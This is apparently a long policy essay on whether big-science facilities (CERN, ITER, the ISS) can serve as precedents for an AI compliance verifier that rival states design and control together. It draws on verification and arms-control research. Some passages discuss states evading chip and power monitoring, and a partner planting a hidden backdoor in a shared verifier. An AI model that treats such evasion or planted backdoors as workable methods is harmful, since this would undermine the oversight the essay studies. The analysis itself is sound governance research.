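# Big-science facilities as models for an AI verifier built by rival states, and where they fail

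## What a jointly built AI verifier would do, and what CERN, ITER and the ISS are

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process through which the member states of an international agreement can judge one another's compliance. It gives the example of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which new methods for checking missiles helped make possible.

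A state may accept limits on its most powerful AI systems if its rival accepts them too, but it is unlikely to do so if it suspects the rival of secretly breaking them. One proposed remedy is an AI system that the rivals design and control together to judge whether each is keeping the agreement. Supporters of joint AI projects often cite three large research facilities as evidence that states can build difficult technology together: CERN, the particle physics laboratory at Geneva; ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; and the International Space Station (ISS). The strength of that evidence depends on what the verifier would have to do and on why the facilities worked.

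### The case of a declared training run

Suppose two rival states agree that neither will carry out an AI training run above a set size without declaring it to the other. In training, a program adjusts a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model they define performs well on a large body of data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the training. The processing power used in training, and the chips that supply it, are called compute.

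The rule concerns compute because outsiders can observe it better than anything else that goes into a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares it with data and algorithms, which people can share freely. A large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of electricity, so others can detect it. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, and a handful of companies dominate the main steps in making them. Engineers can also count the arithmetic operations a run uses, so "above a set size" has a definite meaning. However, a small specialised model, for instance one for military use, could be dangerous and still fall under the threshold.

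Harack and colleagues call the state that must demonstrate its compliance the prover, and the state that examines the evidence the verifier. When two states check each other, each is both prover and verifier. People also use "verifier" for a device or institution that does the checking on a government's behalf, as a jointly built AI verifier would.

The verifier has to check the computing that states declare and search for computing that they don't. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, treats these as separate tasks. Suppose the first state declares a three-month run on ten thousand chips. The second state needs to know that this run really produced the model in question, and that the model has the properties the agreement demands, such as a low score on a test of how much it would help someone build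 a weapon of mass destruction. It also needs an account of what all the other chips in the first state's known data centres were doing in those months. Finally, it needs some assurance that the first state has no secret data centre, or large scattered stock of chips, on which it could have run something else.

Satellites help with the last of these tasks but do little for the others. An analyst can see a building and its power lines in a photograph, but can learn almost nothing from it about the program inside. Harack and colleagues conclude that information a state gathers without its rival's cooperation is of limited use here, and that the prover will have to participate actively.

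The prover, however, has good reasons to refuse access. The records that would best prove its compliance include the weights, the training code and the data, and a rival who sees them can copy them. The same data centres may also run work for the armed forces or intelligence services. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which such agencies will use AI for secret purposes and future treaties may have to cover even those uses. So in the two-state case, each side must learn whether the other complies without seeing its weights, code or military work.

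### Inspectors, instruments and an AI judge

Three different things could do the checking. The oldest is a body of inspectors who visit sites, read records and question staff. Baker and colleagues rate interviews with personnel as relatively simple and well precedented, but of unclear effectiveness, because much depends on how well the accomplices in a violation can lie. Inspectors have another drawback in the two-state case, because they remember the secret files they read and go home to a government that would like to know what was in them.

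Monitoring hardware is a second possibility. Some AI chips already contain security features that could log the chips' activity. Engineers could also attach external devices, such as a tap on the cables between chips or a meter on the power supply, and compare the readings with the declaration. Baker and colleagues think that external devices may be the best way to make existing hardware verifiable, but that states could probably circumvent both these devices and the on-chip features until research has made substantial progress. A power meter can also show that a cluster drew as much power as a declared run would need, but not whether the declaration described that run truthfully.

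A full AI verifier would read the secret records in place of human inspectors. It would run on a sealed computer, compare the logs, code and perhaps the model weights with the declaration, and release only a verdict of compliant or not compliant. In principle, it could see as much as an inspector with every clearance without leaking any secrets. It would still depend on monitoring hardware, since it can judge only the records it receives, and on people to decide how to respond to a finding of non-compliance. The closest current proposals are for places where such a system could run. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre that both sides have verified and that can compute on private data, and Baker and colleagues propose small clusters of chips under mutual physical guard. How an AI verifier would work in such a place, and how someone might fool it, are separate engineering questions.

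A jointly built verifier must also meet three requirements, and a project could meet one without meeting the others. Shared design means that engineers from both states choose, or at least examine, every chip, program and body of training data that goes into the system. Shared control means that neither state can alter it, retrain it, switch it off or read its inputs alone. Trust from both sides means that a state is willing to maintain its own restraint when the verifier reports that its rival is complying, and that a state accused of a violation finds it hard to dismiss the verifier as its rival's tool. Shared design does not guarantee that trust, because each state's engineers work alongside the people most likely to plant a hidden function, meaning secret behaviour that ordinary testing does not reveal.

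### Three facilities and who runs them

CERN builds particle accelerators that physicists from many countries use to study what matter is made of. According to the chapter *High Modernity in Geneva*, the project grew out of a shortage of money as much as a wish for European unity, since no laboratory in impoverished postwar Europe could afford such machines. The physicist Louis de Broglie called in 1949 for a common institution with larger resources. Twelve states signed the founding convention in 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954.

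CERN's membership page, *Our Member States*, lists 25 members and eleven associates. The newest member, Slovenia, joined in 2025. Members contribute to the capital and operating costs and sit on the Council, which takes all the important decisions. Each member has one vote, however much it contributes. Most decisions need a simple majority and a few need two-thirds, though in practice the Council looks for consensus. The United States is an observer, with a status limited to the Large Hadron Collider and its planned upgrade. China has a cooperation agreement, and CERN does not list Russia as a member, associate or cooperating state. Non-members can still take part in the science, because funding agencies from both member and non-member states finance the experiments they collaborate on, while CERN spends much of its budget on the machines. But the states that control CERN are almost all European,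 and few of them would count as adversaries today.

ITER's membership is much closer to the one an AI agreement would need. The project aims to show that fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, can supply energy for peaceful use. Seven parties signed the ITER agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it came fully into force on 24 October 2007, according to ITER's *Status of Organization*. The parties are China, the European Union (through its atomic energy community, Euratom), India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and ITER still lists all seven as members. Switzerland rejoined the European share of the project on 1 January 2026. The United Kingdom dropped out when it left Euratom.

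Europe bears 45.6 per cent of ITER's construction cost and each of the other six members 9.1 per cent. Nine-tenths of the contributions arrive in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings, which each member orders from industry through its own national agency. The arrangement is deliberately clumsy, because every member wants its own firms to learn how to build the fusion reactor that comes after ITER. Each member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property that the project generates, in return for a fraction of the cost.

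A Council of the seven members governs ITER, appointing the Director-General and approving the annual budget, according to ITER's *Governance*. Its voting rules are stricter than CERN's. Article 6 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity on the total budget, the division of costs, the choice of Director-General and the admission of new members, so a member that pays 9.1 per cent can block any change in the total budget. On most other matters, the members try for consensus and, if they fail, vote with weights that reflect their contributions.

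According to the treaty text in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), an American president invited "friends and allies" to join the International Space Station project in 1984; Russia was invited only in December 1993 and accepted within two weeks. Before assembly began, the Americans and Russians practised working together through eleven Space Shuttle flights to the Russian station Mir between 1995 and 1998, according to NASA. The governments signed the present agreement on 29 January 1998, and the first parts went into orbit that year. Crews have lived on board continuously since 2 November 2000, a few months before the treaty entered into force for Canada, Japan, Russia and the United States on 27 March 2001 (Gantt 2002).

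The ISS has five partners: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and the participating European states, which count as one. China is not a partner. Each partner pays for its own part and a share of the common running costs. Under the treaty, they are meant to exchange as little money as possible, so they barter. For example, the European Space Agency kept the use of 51 per cent of its Columbus laboratory and gave up the rest under a barter agreement with NASA in exchange for transport on the Shuttle, according to ESA's *International Space Station legal framework*. NASA alone still spends about $3 billion a year on operations, according to *International Space Station*, a Space.com guide that credits the figure to the agency's inspector general. The management bodies aim for consensus, but the treaty gives the United States the lead role in overall management and coordination. Each partner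 keeps legal jurisdiction over the modules it registers and has the main responsibility for running the hardware it provides, according to NASA's *International Cooperation*.

The three facilities are joint in different ways. CERN's members pay into a common budget, and the organisation builds the accelerator. ITER's members make the parts at home and hand them over to an organisation that assembles the machine and will run it. The space station's partners keep and operate their own modules. If two rivals built a verifier this way, each would own and operate part of the machine used to check them both, and would have to trust the part it did not control.

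### What an argument by analogy needs

The argument from big science is that cooperation worked at an existing facility, so it could also work for an AI verifier, where no one has tried it. This holds only if the verifier would share the features that made the facility succeed and have no additional feature that would have made the facility fail. Many differences, such as whether the verifier is in a tunnel, are harmless. So the first step is to find out why the facility succeeded, which is easy to get wrong because a successful project has many features and not all of them contributed.

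Europe's physicists needed CERN because their countries could not afford a large accelerator separately. If shared cost was what held CERN together, the precedent looks weak for the United States and China, either of which could pay for an AI verifier by itself. A defender of the analogy could reasonably reply that neither country can produce a verifier alone that the other will believe, however much it spends, so the need to build together may be stronger than it was at CERN.

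A jointly built AI verifier would involve two kinds of agreement, because states would pool resources to build it and use it to enforce a rule on computing. Harack and colleagues find that agreements to pool resources toward an international goal are verifiable today, partly because members of joint institutions can usually see where the resources go. They judge that rules on what data centres may compute are not verifiable today but could become so after five years of serious effort. CERN, ITER and the space station are evidence only about pooling resources.

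Three contrasts between the facilities and the verifier could break the analogy, and each is a question that evidence can answer.

- **Open science and secrecy.** Physicists at CERN share what they find, and ITER's members share all its results. A verifier would spend its working life among records that one partner must never see. Did openness hold the facilities together, or did it merely suit them? If their members also managed to cooperate on things that they kept from one another, secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it appears.

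- **Slow hardware and fast obsolescence.** Almost twenty years after the signing of its treaty, ITER is still under construction, and the physics of fusion has waited for it. AI may not wait. Harack and colleagues allow for algorithms improving so fast that a given amount of compute yields drastically more capable models, and for developers spreading one training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. Can rivals agree on a verifier, build it and keep renewing it before the thing that it checks has changed? Perhaps only some of its parts need to keep up.

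- **Low military stakes and direct security consequences.** A partner that leaves a physics laboratory costs the others money and time. A verifier that wrongly reports compliance could leave the state that trusted it behind in a technology with military uses, and unaware of the fact. Harack and colleagues note that most earlier pooling agreements dealt with relatively low-stakes matters. They also name an exception, the European Coal and Steel Community, which touched its members' security and prosperity directly. Did the three facilities last because so little depended on them, or would their institutions have borne more weight?

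## Proposals to copy big-science facilities, and the objections to them

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI, first proposed a "CERN for AI" in 2017. According to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021), he argued that a collaboration as large as CERN would share its results worldwide, include scientists from many disciplines and have enough money for ambitious basic research. These arguments do not concern one state checking another, and neither do most later proposals for a "CERN for AI".

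### One label, many projects

The Simon Institute, a policy organisation in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some proposers want a publicly funded counterweight to commercial AI companies. Others want an international institute to test models for safety, enough computing power to keep Europe competitive, or a joint project to build the most advanced models. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) still had to ask, in its invitation to a debate on the subject, whether the goal was a central facility, a distributed network or a shared fund.

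The European proposals are the most concrete. CLAIRE, a network of AI researchers, has promoted the idea since 2018, and its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure. *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, takes up a call by Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. It proposes an institution that would try to build trustworthy AI systems, with €30–35 billion over three years to give it competitive computing power. The comparison with CERN is fair here, because a single European government would struggle to find that sum, much as none could pay for a large accelerator in the early 1950s. But the members would be friendly states pooling money to build models, with little reason to inspect each other's data centres.

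Sastry and colleagues also start from cost when they explain why people cite CERN, ITER and the space station. They add that an international project would attract fewer objections to its legitimacy than a corporate or national one, especially if its members were democratically accountable and came from every region. They suggest it could supply computing power to any large research project, work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or study how to understand and control AI systems. They don't suggest verification as an aim.

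An essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, is closer to the subject because it is about whether CERN's "depoliticized cooperation" could work for governing AI. That cooperation would be hard for a verifier to reproduce, because a finding that a government has broken a treaty is political however carefully it is made. Physicists can settle a disagreement about a particle without their governments taking much interest.

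Darryl Wright, in a student project for a 2023 course on AI governance, complained that some of the proposals are vague and do not make clear whether they are meant to make AI safer or more capable. He also warned that the comparison with CERN could lead people to think they already know how to build an institution for AI. That danger is greater for a verifier, since calling it a CERN does not settle who its members are or what they make.

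### A safety laboratory and its access problem

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the facilities more carefully. It lists the jobs that international bodies might do and divides them among four possible institutions. CERN and ITER are the models for only one of these, an AI Safety Project. The second, a commission of experts, would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. The third, a governance organisation, would set safety standards and perhaps monitor whether states meet them; one of its models is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The fourth, a "collaborative", would spread access to advanced AI.

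The Safety Project would have a large amount of compute, its own engineers, and access to models through agreements with the leading companies. Researchers from around the world would work on making advanced systems reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues regard safety as a public good, which tends to be underfunded when everyone waits for someone else to pay. A common project would give states a place to contribute. They also point to how CERN handles inventions. The project would publish its safety findings, while its members could jointly own commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply.

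The proposal's main difficulty is that a researcher who can examine a model closely may also be able to copy the weights, imitate the model by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Companies might therefore refuse to take part. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, compartmentalising information and giving each researcher only as much access as the work requires. Researchers can test a model for dangerous behaviour by sending it questions over a network connection. To study a model's inner workings they need the weights, but perhaps only those of an older, less sensitive model.

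These remedies would help a verifier less than they help a laboratory. A verifier will often have to judge the newest and most sensitive model, so it can't substitute an older one. Restricting membership wouldn't help either, because the obvious party to exclude is the rival whose trust the verifier is supposed to earn.

The institution that Ho and colleagues model on CERN does safety research, and some other body would have to check compliance. They do foresee AI helping with those checks. In discussing the governance organisation, they mention that automated monitoring, perhaps with AI, might allow closer inspection of large training runs without compromising secrets. They also imagine that the collaborative's models could help monitor compliance with AI regulations. They develop neither idea much, and they expect adequate monitoring across the major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult.

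### Joint laboratories that would need a verifier

Ho and colleagues would leave the companies' own laboratories in place, but *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes allowing only one advanced AI laboratory in the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. The consortium would develop AGI slowly, in a highly secure facility, and share the benefits among its member states.

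Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER because both keep control of a technology by concentrating the equipment in one place. They note that no single nation could replicate ITER, given its cost and complexity. Nobody had to ban rival colliders, because hardly anyone could afford to build one. But several companies can pay for an advanced AI training run, so the consortium would need a ban to keep its monopoly.

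The ban would apply to all outside training runs above a certain size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block anything larger, and the proposal points out that these companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. That might be enough within one country, but a government would have only its rival's word that the rival's cloud companies were obeying and that no military data centre was exempt. Hausenloy and colleagues say that the signatories would be responsible for mutual verification, and a note compares this to the inspections in proposals for an "IAEA for AI". They say that they do not address the political feasibility of the ban or the detailed rules for enforcing it.

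Work inside the consortium would have little in common with work at CERN. The computers would have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept lifestyle monitoring and risk prison if they disclosed secrets. Even researchers from member countries would receive results only after vetting. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that broad membership may conflict with security, and propose letting many states join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. A rival state that joined only the ban would then be limiting its own AI development while relying on work it couldn't see.

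In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the United States and China share a laboratory from the start. They argue that arms control is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons because a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines, inventions and wealth that the same models might have produced, whereas a state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. A model costs almost nothing to copy, so the leading state could cancel its lead at any time by giving its model to its rival. But a promise to do so is not credible, since the leading state could train a better model in secret and hand over a worse one.

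One proposal is for two rival states to build a joint laboratory that is better than any other. Two leading companies, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into it, and both governments would direct their AI investments there until it had the largest stock of compute in the world. It would produce one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The governments would divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a state that could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies of the same model would still be far behind. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, each government would know it had access to the best AI available.

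It would be hard to confirm that the laboratory is at the frontier, because each government would have to know that its rival has no better model hidden elsewhere. This is the original verification problem. Dividing compute equally raises it again, because each side would have to count the other's chips. Goldstein and Salib could reply that a secret project would lack the best researchers and most of the money, so fairly loose checks would be enough. This is plausible, provided that both governments really send their best people. Goldstein and Salib also welcome leaks, because the laboratory is meant to help both countries advance through the exchange of ideas, but in a verifier the same exchange would be a security failure.

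*My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by Miles Brundage, who used to work on AI policy at OpenAI, comes closer to describing the parts of a verifier. Brundage imagines a civilian project that begins with a few companies and countries and gradually grows. The partners would first develop highly secure chips and data centres, then work on safety research and agree on a plan for building more powerful systems. They would pool their efforts to build those systems only after that, and would finally distribute the benefits around the world.

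Security comes first because a project that pooled everyone's discoveries before it could protect them would probably lose them to thieves. When Brundage wrote, AI data centres were either large and insecure or secure and small. Some chips had a protected area for secret data, but it was too small for a full-sized model. He therefore wants joint research on better protection for chips, along with location trackers and identity numbers that nobody can alter. He argues that mature versions of these features would let states negotiate a wider range of agreements. He also wants experts to attack the project's defences regularly, and suggests the US National Security Agency for the job if the American government is closely involved. A Chinese partner might well object, and Brundage admits that it would be hard to involve governments without making it look as if the security services had taken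 over the project.

Brundage isn't sure what the plan for military AI would be, though he says the project might produce surveillance tools that could detect breaches of arms-control agreements while protecting privacy. He accepts that the project could become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy, and that a member with a secret project of its own might use its vote to slow the others down. A state could still have reasons to join, such as facing less danger from its rivals' military AI and having a say in how the project is run. But Brundage grants that there may be no trust at all between the United States and China, and thinks that more work on verifying AI agreements would give a better idea of what is possible. He sees verification as partly a prerequisite for a CERN for AI.

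Company leaders who like the idea face the same condition. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied "I think so" and said he had always dreamed of a scientific collaboration as AGI drew near, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). His answer depended on the other companies being willing, and in practice he would need some way to find out whether they had really stopped.

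### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

If a joint laboratory needs a body to check its members, it may make more sense to set up that body first. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, assigns training and monitoring to separate institutions. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models together in a megaproject, which leaves agreements with adversaries to its fifth and last phase. A separate International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would do the monitoring.

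The agency would set safety standards, check whether states and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to start small. At first it could compare what companies published with what they had promised to publish. Remote checks on chips would come later, and eventually auditors might visit data centres. He points out that the IAEA's first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN member states now belong to it. A companion agreement would give states an incentive to cooperate by allowing advanced chips to go only to countries with certified rules. That incentive would be weaker for a rival able to make such chips itself.

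Belfield also answers critics of the comparison with the IAEA. Some doubt that states agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear technology in 1957. He replies that the leading states already accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, and he says tests of new models will provide better evidence. Others object that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield accepts this for a finished model but not for its training, which by 2030 could take tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. Critics also charge that the IAEA itself has failed, and he answers that most assessments find it remarkably successful.

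Belfield's reply about software is less conclusive than it appears, because even a data centre that nobody could hide reveals little about the programs inside. He recognises that inspections could reveal sensitive information, and calls for research and pilot projects to find procedures that avoid this. The inspectors would therefore still need something like the verifier. Belfield also says that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found good ways to spread training over many sites.

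People who favour inspectors can make a harsher argument, that a CERN for AI is a distraction. A new public laboratory would start well behind the companies, and its discoveries would not oblige any company to stop doing something dangerous. A merger of all the leading companies would change that, but it looks politically unfeasible. If the main problem is a lack of political will and enforcement, governments should first agree on what to prohibit and then create a body to enforce it. Designing a laboratory would delay both steps.

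Goldstein and Salib reject the premise, because they think states will never agree to forgo the benefits of advanced AI. Joint projects can also be defended on more practical grounds. Baker and colleagues found that states could probably circumvent the instruments inspectors have now. Someone has to develop better ones, and a government is unlikely to trust an instrument that comes entirely from its rival's laboratory. This is a good argument for a joint facility that produces only verification equipment, though it would be much smaller than what most of these proposals describe. Brundage's first step comes closest, but he intends its secure chips and data centres as preparation for building powerful AI.

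### Could rivals do the research together?

Rivals might endanger themselves by working on such equipment together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related problem. It identifies the risks of joint research using basic ideas from game theory about why states cooperate, then assesses how far work in four areas of AI safety would expose a state to those risks. It doesn't measure the benefits or claim to have definitively identified the best areas.

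They consider four kinds of risk:

- Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, when a state would have preferred to be the only one with the improvement.
- It could help a rival to catch up with the leader.
- It could expose sensitive information about strategic technology. Tests of whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, for example, draw on knowledge that governments keep secret.
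- It could give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by placing a backdoor, or hidden function, in infrastructure that the partners develop together.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly well suited to cooperation. This is easy to believe for verification, because a better method of checking a training run does not obviously make anyone's model more powerful. A state may also gain when its rival learns how to check, because the first state's promises become more credible.

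However, the finding is about research into verification mechanisms. A jointly built verifier would also be jointly developed infrastructure, where Bucknall and colleagues expect backdoors. Two teams can publish papers on how to detect an undeclared training run and check each other's arguments. But once they build a machine that reads both states' secrets, a single altered component could compromise it even if the research is sound. The finding therefore supports the first stage of a joint project, the research, better than it supports the finished device.

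In explaining why rivals cooperate on technology, they mention the space station and ITER as cases where states pooled expertise and money because the project was too expensive or difficult for one of them. Their example of cooperation that reduces uncertainty between rivals is the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, or could supply the aircraft itself. A verifier is more like that aircraft than like a fusion reactor, since both sides must accept an instrument that one of them could have tampered with.

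Some cooperation between rival states requires very little trust. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. An AI verifier would be far more complicated, and one government could not reassure the other by sending a description of it.

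Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers in AI safety. The two governments had cooperated much less by the time of the study. AI first became a topic for a meeting between the two presidents in 2023. Officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which states pursue a common goal independently, from collaboration, in which they work on it jointly. By these definitions, the nuclear agreement was coordination, while a verifier that both countries design and control would need collaboration.

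Several of the people behind these assessments have also worked together. Robert Trager and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both Ho and colleagues' study and Bucknall and colleagues' study. Brundage co-wrote the first of these and, with Belfield, the work by Sastry and colleagues. Their agreement that verification deserves more research is informed, but it would carry more weight if they had reached it separately. None of them could observe rivals building an AI verifier, so their estimates of the risk remain judgements. For evidence from practice, Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War.

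## Theory of the trade-off between openness and security

One risk Bucknall and colleagues see in joint research is that a rival will learn something it can use. Arms inspections carry the same risk, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Their theory helps show how much one can conclude about a verifier from CERN's openness.

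### What each side gains and loses from access

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could in principle save money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would produce, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. They ask why states refuse to allow this.

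Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, one that might arm and one that wants to prevent it. In AI agreements, these are called the prover and the verifier. In each round, the verifier either makes a peaceful offer on whatever the two states dispute or takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The prover decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It can then secretly invest in arms, though the investment may fail. The verifier is more likely to detect the investment if the prover is open. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results still hold when both states can arm, as two AI rivals could.

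An agreement has to meet two requirements. Under the transparency requirement, the verifier must be likely enough to detect cheating that the prover would rather comply. For an agreement without inspections, this means:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here τ is the probability that the verifier detects an investment, λ is the probability that the investment succeeds in one round, and k is the cost of the investment. S is how much better off the two states together are under the agreement than if it collapsed. W is the prover's expected payoff from a conflict once it has armed, V is its payoff if punished, and δ is a discount on future rounds. The left-hand side is what the prover stands to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. If cheating would succeed faster or bring a larger advantage, τ has to be higher. Inspections raise τ, but they can also change what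 each state would get if the agreement broke down.

The security requirement exists because inspectors may find weak points in a base's defences, recruit spies or learn about weapons that the agreement doesn't cover. If they learn enough, the verifier does better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it knows. It can't credibly promise not to, so the prover refuses to let it see that much.

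The verifier therefore needs a minimum level of access to be reassured, and the prover can safely allow only up to a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level satisfies both, and the states keep arming even though an agreement would have left both better off. They can avoid this problem if the verifier sees enough from outside, with satellites or spies, or if access reveals nothing useful except whether the prover is complying. In the second case, Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the prover loses nothing by opening up further.

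### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a state gains 40 units by cheating if nobody notices, and loses 10 if the verifier catches it. When the probability of detection is p, cheating pays if 40(1 − p) is greater than 10p, which is true whenever p is below 0.8. The verifier therefore needs at least 80 per cent detection. Suppose also that the prover can safely give up 5 units of security, and that beyond this the verifier would be tempted to exploit what it had learned. The two states consider three levels of access:

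| Access | Chance of detecting cheating | Security cost to the prover | Enough for the verifier? | Safe for the prover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | 20% | 0 | No | Yes |
| Scheduled visits | 60% | 2 | No | Yes |
| Unrestricted inspection | 90% | 10 | Yes | No |

No level of openness is acceptable to both sides, so they reach no agreement. A compromise would give them scheduled visits, which the verifier can't rely on.

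Suppose engineers build a device that examines everything an unrestricted inspection would but reports much less. The chance of detection stays at 90 per cent, and the loss of security falls from 10 to 4. An agreement is now possible, although neither state trusts the other more than before.

A jointly built AI verifier is meant to be a device of this kind. Coe and Vaynman discuss a human version, a third party with full access that would reveal only whether a state was complying. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both states must believe that the third party is impartial and that the rival's spies haven't infiltrated it. The United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s.

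In the final case, all three security costs are zero, as in a collider experiment whose members have no military secrets on the site. Unrestricted inspection is then the best choice because it detects the most and has no security cost. The same states, acting just as sensibly, would refuse it if its security cost were 10.

### What makes the trade-off severe

According to Coe and Vaynman, the severity of the trade-off depends on how closely the verifier has to look and what other secrets it would see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, which Britain opposed, partly because some of its stocks of war material had become so low that it depended on other countries not knowing.

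Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To prove that the programmes were over, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid the weapons and guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him.

The device in the example has a historical counterpart in the 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. This sensor was a forerunner of the information barrier, which shows an inspector only a yes or no. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*,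 point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, such as neutron emissions from a missile's warheads. They see nothing comparable yet for AI.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three historical settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

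Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, trace the problem to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert it. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is highly integrated, an inspector checking one thing will see many others. Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period. They expect agreements to be easiest for technologies that are distinguishable and have few uses, and hardest for those that are indistinguishable and widespread, which they call the "dead zone".

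Long-range missiles became easier to limit by agreement as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger and still flew from well-known sites, while missiles stood in hardened underground silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

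Coe and Vaynman attribute the same success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe respond by citing a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the rockets. Both factors probably helped, but the distinction matters for AI because better satellites would do little to help check a data centre, whereas a state could make its military and civilian computing easier to tell apart by moving the military work to separate sites.

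In biotechnology, by contrast, the dangerous agents are microscopic, much of the work has peaceful uses, and the industry has spread through the civilian economy. States banned biological weapons, but the treaty has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe count this as only moderate support for their theory, since an agreement exists. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control for designers of AI agreements, Daley (2026) adds that disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls also caused the verification talks to fail. He thinks the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle.

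### CERN, ITER, the space station and a data centre

Vaynman and Volpe's scheme classifies weapons, so it has to be extended to cover the three facilities. CERN is the easiest to place. A collider is huge, has few uses and is separate from the member states' armed forces, so it is both distinguishable and niche. Visitors learn little that CERN's physicists wouldn't tell them anyway. CERN's members also haven't promised each other any restraint that they need to check. Since CERN faces neither the transparency nor the security requirement, its long life is no evidence that it could meet them.

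ITER is closer to nuclear technology, which Vaynman and Volpe class as niche but with civilian and military uses that are hard to distinguish. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so states need intrusive inspections. States have accepted these inspections because nuclear sites reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would spy on their nuclear industry but did not mention wider military secrets.

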